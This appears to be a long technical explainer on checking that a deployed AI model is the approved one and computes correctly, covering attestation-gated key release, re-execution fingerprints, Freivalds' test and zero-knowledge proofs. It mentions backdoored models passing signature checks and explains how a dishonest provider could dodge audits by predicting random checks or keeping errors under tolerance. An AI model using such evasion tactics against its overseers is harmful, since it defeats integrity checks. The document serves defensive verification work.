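A model backdoored before signing passes signature checks just as a clean one does. Google (2025) says its guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If an intruder had altered the training program, the company itself would sign the damaged model.

Google (2023) acknowledged that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model and proposed adding SLSA, a format for recording how software was built. For a model, this record could include the training program and the hash of the dataset. In 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still listed training-data sources and hardware as future additions to the OpenSSF format. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) also asks that an attested machine produce the record. This is sensible because a compromised training machine could sign a false record.

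### A complete load

Suppose the model owner licenses its weights to the hospital's provider. The provider may run the model but must not be able to copy it. The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, with a signature check added and the key encrypted for one machine.

1. The owner signs the image of a confidential virtual machine and encrypts the weights. It gives the decryption key to a key service along with a policy, which names the approved image and requires firmware 4.3 or later, debugging off and GPUs in confidential mode.
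2. The provider stores the encrypted weights and starts the virtual machine from the approved image.
3. The verifier sends a nonce. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and returns evidence from the CPU and GPUs, tied to the nonce and the temporary public key.
4. The verifier checks the evidence against its reference values and the policy. It may pass part of this work to NVIDIA's or Intel's attestation service, as in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*.
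5. The key service confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result. It then encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts first the key and then the weights, all inside protected memory, and compares the files with the signed manifest.
7. The model starts accepting requests.

The weights may take up hundreds of gigabytes, but their key can be as short as 32 bytes, so the provider can copy the encrypted files well in advance and wait only for the key. The temporary key pair prevents a relay attack like the one on attested TLS. If the provider forwarded evidence from a good machine to obtain the key for a bad one, only the good machine could decrypt the reply.

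Now suppose the provider adds a server that still runs firmware 4.2, with the flaw that 4.3 fixed. The chip is genuine, the image is approved and the nonce is fresh, but the verifier finds that the firmware is older than 4.3 and rejects the evidence. The key service therefore sends no key, and the server cannot decrypt its copy of the weights. Replaying the first server's successful exchange would not help, because it contains an old nonce and a key encrypted for another machine. The provider has to install version 4.3 and restart the server, which must then answer a new nonce.

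A machine that already has a key can still use it after the owner starts refusing new requests. If the owner later requires firmware 4.4, the first server can keep running on 4.3. Microsoft therefore treats each release as a lease, which the machine must renew with new evidence. The owner still relies on the approved software to delete the key when the lease ends.

The owner also has to know what that software can do, since an approved program that includes a function for exporting weights can still export them. According to NVIDIA, the parties usually agree on signed software, logging rules and permitted network connections instead of reading each other's source code. For a program that handles patient records, NVIDIA suggests they may also need a source review, an outside audit or a reproducible build.

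### Adding the weights to the attestation report

A correct attestation report can still fail to identify the model, because the launch measurement covers only what the machine loads at the start, and the machine usually loads the weights later from a separate disk.

Containers, the packages in which Kubernetes runs programs, have the same problem. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two containers on one protected machine have identical attestation reports, because the machine took its measurements before either container started. If key release depended only on these launch measurements, one program could fetch a key meant for another. The company now ties each key to a program's image and its start-up options, so even the right program gets no key if it is started with the wrong options.

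To identify the weights, the owner can put the manifest's hash into the settings that the machine measures at launch, and have the software refuse any other weights. Each new version of the model then changes the launch measurement, so verifiers need a new reference value. A more flexible method is to measure the manifest when the weights load, either in a runtime register or in the 64 bytes that TDX and SEV-SNP reports leave for such data:

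report data = SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key ‖ manifest hash)

SHA-512 produces a 64-byte hash. The hospital can repeat the calculation because it chose the nonce, sees the public key when it connects, and can hash the manifest that the owner signed. If the provider had loaded a cheaper model, the result would differ.

The launch measurement must also cover the software that hashes the weights. Otherwise a modified version could report the approved hash and load different weights.

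Customers who reach a model through an ordinary interface never see an attestation report. Sharif's individual proposal to the IETF lists silent substitution of a weaker model as one of the threats. The proposal would give each version of a model, including versions in smaller number formats, its own signing key and use that key to sign every answer.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an open format for release policies called the Weight Custody Manifest. Most confidential AI services protect customers' data, but OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says this format "protects the model from the customer". Siddique also wrote the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, which describes the design.

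The manifest identifies the weights, lists the approved software measurements and specifies what hardware evidence a machine must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign the manifest. The key service stores the identity of the approved manifest in advance. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a manifest with their own valid signatures and a policy that accepts any machine. The format also requires a machine that misses a renewal to stop serving the model and erase its key.

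In the public demonstration, the key service released a key for an approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement. Both requests used synthetic evidence generated by ordinary software, and the key was a placeholder. The demonstration loaded no weights and used no TEE, so it tested little more than whether the service can compare a measurement with a list of approved ones. The format also comes with 91 public test cases, but these use synthetic root certificates and do not verify the signatures on GPU evidence, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

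OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. Those runs are better evidence that the format works, though OPAQUE also designed the format. They can't address the theft of a hardware signing key, as in TEE.fail. Siddique also cautions that a state change in the Python code does not prove that a production server has erased its key from memory.

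### What outsiders can check in deployed services

Several companies now run models in attested or similarly protected environments, but they let outsiders check very different things.

| Service | Software open to inspection | Who has examined it | What outsiders must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Every production image, after a delay | Auditors of server set-up, and independent researchers | Apple's chips and the security of its data centres |
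| Apple's service on Google Cloud | All program files, promised in June 2026 | Research programme promised for later in 2026 | Hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google, and the gradual introduction of protections |
| Google Private AI Compute | Hashes of server programs | NCC Group, for selected parts | Google's own attestation checks and its TPU platform |
| Meta Private Processing | Measurements in an outside ledger | Trail of Bits | That a phone has reached the machine described in the report |
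| OpenAI and Anthropic | Design papers | No public review of a running service | Nearly everything, until customers can check a live service |

Apple gives outsiders the most to inspect. According to The Stack, it promised to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it. A phone may therefore trust an image for up to three months before outsiders can read it, although the log entry prevents Apple from substituting a cleaner version later. Researchers can also run the genuine software on their own computers. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how one researcher found a serious flaw in the code that sets up new servers, and Apple paid $150,000 for the finding. Publication led to real scrutiny in this case, but the flaw was in approved software. Auditors also report every quarter on how Apple sets up and protects its servers, though Apple says they give no opinion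 on its AI services.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of its models would run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base and promises to publish it too. This precaution is useful because attacks such as Mior start from the host. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. It also keeps a log of every Google server in the service, so a forged report from an unknown machine should fail. Google Cloud says it developed the open-source host software with Apple.

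Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a more closed system. Google publishes a hash of each server program before using it, but nobody can reconstruct a program from its hash. Google's systems compare each server with internal reference values and give approved servers a secret key. Phones accept servers that can prove they have this key. In 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. NCC Group reports that ten of its consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing the overall design and selected components.

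At that time, the service discarded a user's data after each session, which limited what an intruder could steal. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory that works across a user's devices. Users will also have to trust Google to protect the stored data, and the NCC Group review predates this feature.

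In Meta's system, phones compare a server's measurements with a ledger that an outside company keeps. This check does not prevent the relay attack that Sardar and colleagues found.

The AI laboratories are at an earlier stage. OpenAI and Anthropic both published design papers on private inference, and OpenAI then said in November 2026 that it was testing the technique (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). In a related use, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a sealed environment meant to hide the test questions from the model's owner and the weights from the tester (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*). Cohere plans to publish the full serving software for its confidential service so that auditors can check it for logging and leaks (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

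Published code still needs competent reviewers. In November 2026, attackers ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's protected machines by exploiting flaws in its software, although the TEE itself worked as intended. An outside company had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July and had noticed a missing password, but not the two flaws that made the attack possible. Miller also describes a weakness in the encryption used by Venice, a reseller of private inference. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had overlooked it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these smaller services. A hospital should therefore ask whether the code is public, who has reviewed it, and how thoroughly.

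### When the key service stops the model

Attestation-gated key release adds several services that can stop the model when they fail.

Suppose a server needs the key service, the verifier and NVIDIA's attestation service to load model weights, and each is available 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. All three would be available about 99.7% of the time (0.999³), so new servers would be unable to start for about 26 hours a year.

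Servers that already hold the key keep running until they need to renew it. With one-hour leases, a three-hour outage would stop every server. With 24-hour leases, most would keep running, but a server with a newly discovered flaw could keep its key for up to a day. A hospital running the model on its own premises might also lose its internet connection. Microsoft handles this by checking evidence locally, though a disconnected site will not learn about new revocations.

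A wrong reference value can do more damage than an outage, because spare servers don't help. Suppose the provider installs firmware 4.4 on all 200 servers, but the verifier's list of good measurements ends at 4.3. Each server passes its checks until it is updated, then fails the next one. The verifier's operator should add the new measurement before the update begins, and the provider should try the update on one server first. The old measurement can stay on the list until the update is complete, unless it belongs to firmware with a serious flaw.

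After a few such failures, engineers may want a switch that turns the checks off in an emergency. Phala, another provider of private inference, had a breach in November 2026 on a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. A second key service that enforces the same policy is safer than a bypass, although it gives the owner another copy of the key to protect.

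## Checking a result without trusting the machine

A machine can pass attestation and still multiply wrongly, and an attacker with a stolen key can forge the attestation report. Checking the answer itself would catch both problems. The hospital could run the whole model again on a computer it trusts, but then it would not need the provider's machine. The more useful methods either take much less work than the original computation or leave the extra work to the provider.

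### Freivalds' test

In 1977, Freivalds published a quick way to check a matrix product. Suppose a provider claims that C is the product of A and B. The checker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which are equal if the claim is true.

In the earlier checksum example, A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]]. The provider returns C = [[19,22],[47,50]], where the 47 should be 43. If each entry of r is 0 or 1, the checker can choose from four vectors.

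| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 50) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 47) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 97) | Caught |

The chance of missing an error is at most half. If an entry in column j of C is wrong by d, changing the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides by d in that row, so at most one of the two choices can make the gap zero. Each further round with a new random vector at least halves the chance, so 20 rounds miss an error less than once in a million.

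Multiplying two n × n matrices in the standard way takes n³ multiplications. The test needs three matrix-vector products (Br, A(Br) and Cr) of n² multiplications each, so it takes 3/n as many multiplications as the full product. For n = 4,096, that is about 1/1,365, and 20 rounds take about 1.5%. One round can be enough if the numbers are integers modulo a large prime p and the checker picks the entries of r from all p values. The chance of missing an error is then at most 1/p, according to *Maverick* (2026), a design for private and verifiable inference. For a 31-bit prime, that is about one in two billion.

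The provider must not know the vector in advance. If it knew that the checker would use (1, 1), it could raise the 43 by 4 and lower the 50 by 4, and the row would still add up to 93. Every vector has a similar weakness, so the checker should choose r only after the provider has sent C or a hash of it. The matrix checksums described earlier use fixed vectors, which is reasonable for detecting defects because a defect can't adapt to the check.

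Rounding weakens the guarantee because, as with checksums, the checker has to allow some tolerance t. The argument about the two choices still works for an error larger than about 2t, because the gap cannot be within t of zero for both choices. Smaller errors may pass every round, and a dishonest provider can keep its changes that small.

The test also requires the matrices. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that an auditor cannot apply it to secret weights without some other proof of what the weights are. The test saves no work when a model multiplies a matrix by a single vector, as it does when writing one token for one user, because checking the product then takes as much work as computing it.

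### Running the answer again

A checker with the weights can avoid that last problem by waiting for the finished answer. A model has to generate its tokens one at a time, but a checker can process them all at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often gives three to five times the throughput. The method works for open models, and for closed ones if the owner trusts an auditor with the weights.

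*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao, Liang and Guestrin found 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. A provider can save money by storing the weights in fewer bits or running a smaller model.

Results are hard to check because machines that run the same computation as claimed can still produce different outputs. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with no randomness in its choice of words, and produced 80 different answers. A checker therefore has to decide how much difference to accept.

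*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that compares numbers inside the model. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, along with their positions, and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them less than small ones. The checker recalculates the values and rejects the result if more than 38 of the 128 have a different exponent. It also sets limits on differences in the fraction bits.

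| What the provider ran | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model and prompt, on various GPUs and software | At most 28 |
| The right model with hidden extra instructions | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The limit of 38 falls in a wide gap, so TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. The gap was much narrower when comparing 16-bit with 8-bit arithmetic, and Ong and colleagues expect small changes to a prompt or to the weights to be harder to detect. A provider can also write the answer with a cheap model and then run the real model once over the finished text, which produces a correct fingerprint even though the real model did not choose the words.

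Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR closes that gap by checking the choice of words. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise, and over 98% of their tokens match. When a token doesn't match, the checker measures how far its total falls below the highest. Suppose the checker's totals are 7.31 for "daily" and 7.29 for "twice". If the provider wrote "twice", rounding could explain the difference of 0.02. If it wrote a word with a total of 4.10, the difference of 3.21 would be suspicious.

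The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with runs on machines known to run the model correctly. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method separated 4-bit weights from the correct 16-bit ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect when the only change was storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits. Providers send no extra data, but they have to agree on the seed. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but it requires providers to send fingerprints, as TOPLOC does, and it does not check the choice of words.

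The tolerance depends on which machines are used as the honest reference. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from two types of GPU, the standard version of Token-DiFR could no longer reliably detect a small change in one model's randomness setting. A different honest serving program produced gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit shortcut, so a tolerance that accepted the program would also accept the shortcut. For the same reason, re-execution will probably miss hardware errors as small as those on most of Amazon's defective servers.

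### Checking a sample of requests

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a hospital that checked 1,000 batches would wrongly accuse an honest provider about ten times. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit so that an honest request fails less than once in 100,000 times, a rate extrapolated from tests on only thousands of requests. At this limit, the check caught 42–99% of requests answered by a smaller model, but only 1.3–10.3% of requests run in 8-bit arithmetic.

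Repeated audits make up for the low detection rate. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of those. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider. By the 3/p rule used earlier for rare hardware faults, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. That number doesn't grow with the size of the service. Guo and colleagues suggest auditing 3,000 requests a day and rejecting the provider after four or more alarms. An honest provider would fail less than once in ten million days. The cheating one would have at least a 30% chance of failing each day, and less than a 1-in-40,000 chance of lasting a month. Recording the necessary data reduced the provider's throughput by at most 1%. The audits themselves took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference, which is practical only because few requests are audited.

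The scheme assumes that the provider cheats to save money and cannot recognise the auditor's requests. It offers little protection against someone who alters only one kind of answer. If an attacker altered the answers to one request in a million, such as requests for advice about chest pain, 3,000 random audits would have only about a 0.3% chance of including an altered answer. The prototype also performs its audits inside Intel TDX, so the auditor still has to trust attestation.

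### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets a provider convince the hospital without giving anyone the weights.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them.
2. It runs the model on the hospital's prompt and keeps the intermediate results.
3. It constructs a proof that each result follows from the previous one and the committed weights, and that the answer follows from the last result.
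4. The hospital checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

Many systems use a method called sumcheck, which can make the proof far smaller than the computation. Like Freivalds' test, sumcheck reduces a claim about a large calculation to a claim about one value at a random point that the provider could not predict. In a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

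These proofs normally use whole numbers, because a floating-point answer depends on the order of addition, which leaves no single correct result to prove. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converts a language model into an exact integer version and does the arithmetic modulo a 31-bit prime. Small primes make the calculation fast, but they also make it easier for different numbers to count as equal. Modulo 97, for example, 100 and 3 are the same number, so a provider could use 3 where the model should have 100. *Sable* prevents this by also proving that every value stays within limits.

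Proving has become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg describes FlashProve, a recent system from Anthropic.

| System | Model size | What it proved | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion | One pass through the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
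| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | The next token after each 1,024-token passage, by default | About 220 seconds for 24 passages on one GPU | Yes |
| *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) | 70 billion | 5 of the model's 163 parts | 1,259 seconds on CPUs | No |

In 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take 23 days, assuming every token needs its own proof. Sable covers twice as many tokens in a minute and a half, so the view that proofs are impossible for useful models is out of date.

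Proving an AI's answer is still expensive. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, so a provider that proved every answer would need dozens of times as many GPUs. Proving a single 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, which a hospital might pay to check one disputed summary. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one CPU core.

The provider also has to serve the integer version of the model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time, although the integer versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers from ordinary serving software instead, but needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Sable is also unsuitable for secret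 weights, because about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal them.

Lim and Yong reduce the cost by proving only part of the computation. They divide a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 parts, and the provider commits to the values that pass between them. It then proves the two parts that handle the prompt and the answer, along with three of the other 161, chosen at random. If k of N parts are checked and m are false, the chance of catching at least one is

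1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from N. For one false part this is simply k/N, here 3/161 or 1.9%. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), which applies the same formula to compressed model files, concludes that spot checks are weakest where detection matters most.

The random choice must come after the commitment, for the same reason that the checker in Freivalds' test must hide the vector. If the provider can calculate which parts the checker will select, it can change its false values slightly and try again until the selection misses them. On a small model, each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds.

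### Choosing between attestation, re-execution and proof

| | Attestation | Re-execution | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | The manufacturer's keys are secret, the protected hardware is sound and nobody has tampered with it | The checker is honest and has the weights and a sound machine | The cryptography is secure, and the equations describe the intended model |
| Extra cost | A few per cent for large models on well-configured servers | A second, faster run of each answer checked | 41–50 times the original computation with Sable |
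| Who can read the prompt | Only the attested software | The provider and the checker | The provider and anyone who checks the proof |
| Who can read the weights | Only the attested software, if the owner encrypts them | The provider and the checker | The provider, and possibly the checker if the proof is not zero-knowledge |
| Hardware faults caught | None in the arithmetic | Those larger than the tolerance, in the answers checked | Any that make a proved answer wrong |
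| Attackers caught | Those who change measured software but cannot forge a report | Those who make large enough changes to the answers checked | Any who change a proved answer |

The rows on secrecy are especially important to the hospital. A proof can show that a summary came from the right model, but the provider must read the patient records to produce the proof. Re-execution exposes the records to another party as well. A sensible arrangement would be to run the model on an attested server and rerun a random sample on a second attested server with different GPUs. The second run would catch large arithmetic errors that attestation does not detect, and both servers would hide the records from their operators as long as the hardware protection held.

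### Verifying how a model was trained

Regulators' rules, by contrast, often concern how a developer made a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) states that regulators cannot independently verify the totals that developers report.

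A full cryptographic proof of a large training run is far from practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that took 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

One system proves how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A regulator could use such a proof to check a safety score without seeing the weights. The regulator would learn nothing from it about the training data or the amount of computation.

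Re-execution is more promising for the training itself. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used. An inspector repeats the training for some of the intervals between saved copies and compares the results, allowing for rounding differences. If the developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including a false one. Shavit proposed having the chips themselves record hashes of the weights and repeating the work on a cluster both sides trust. Ansari notes that nobody has yet proved such methods secure against a developer who fakes the records.

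Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, from deployable now to speculative.

| What a regulator or another state wants to know | Possible evidence | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a site contains a large computing cluster | Power use and physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Who is renting many chips | Identity checks by cloud companies | Near-term |
| Where a chip is | The time it takes to answer a signed message | Near-term |
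| What program ran | Attestation from a TEE | Needs research and development |
| How many operations a chip performed | A protected counter on the chip | Needs research and development |
| How a developer trained a model | Saved weights and repeated training | Needs research and development |
| Whether several governments approved a run | Chips that require all their signatures | Speculative |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A signal can travel at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. Counting operations is harder. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters, but they exist for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari's rating of attestation is partly based on the old limit of one GPU in NVIDIA's confidential mode. The limit is now eight, which is still far too small for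 large training runs.

Verification between states is the hardest case because the country under inspection owns the machines and controls the building. It could, without interruption, carry out the physical attacks used to forge attestation reports. Ansari argues that treaty hardware only needs to leave traces of tampering that inspectors can find later, not prevent tampering altogether. Nuclear inspections follow a similar principle.

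Inspectors also learn nothing about undeclared chips from good evidence about declared ones. A developer could split a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations is split into 58 jobs of 10²² each. To detect such a split, inspectors would need chip registries, power records and information shared between providers.

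Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counters and similar mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even if work started immediately, they would not be widespread before 2032. Ansari expects the few countries that dominate advanced chip-making to lose their power to require such features between about 2032 and 2036. Those dates are one author's judgement, but an agreement reached in the next few years would have to depend mainly on inspections, power monitoring and sales records.
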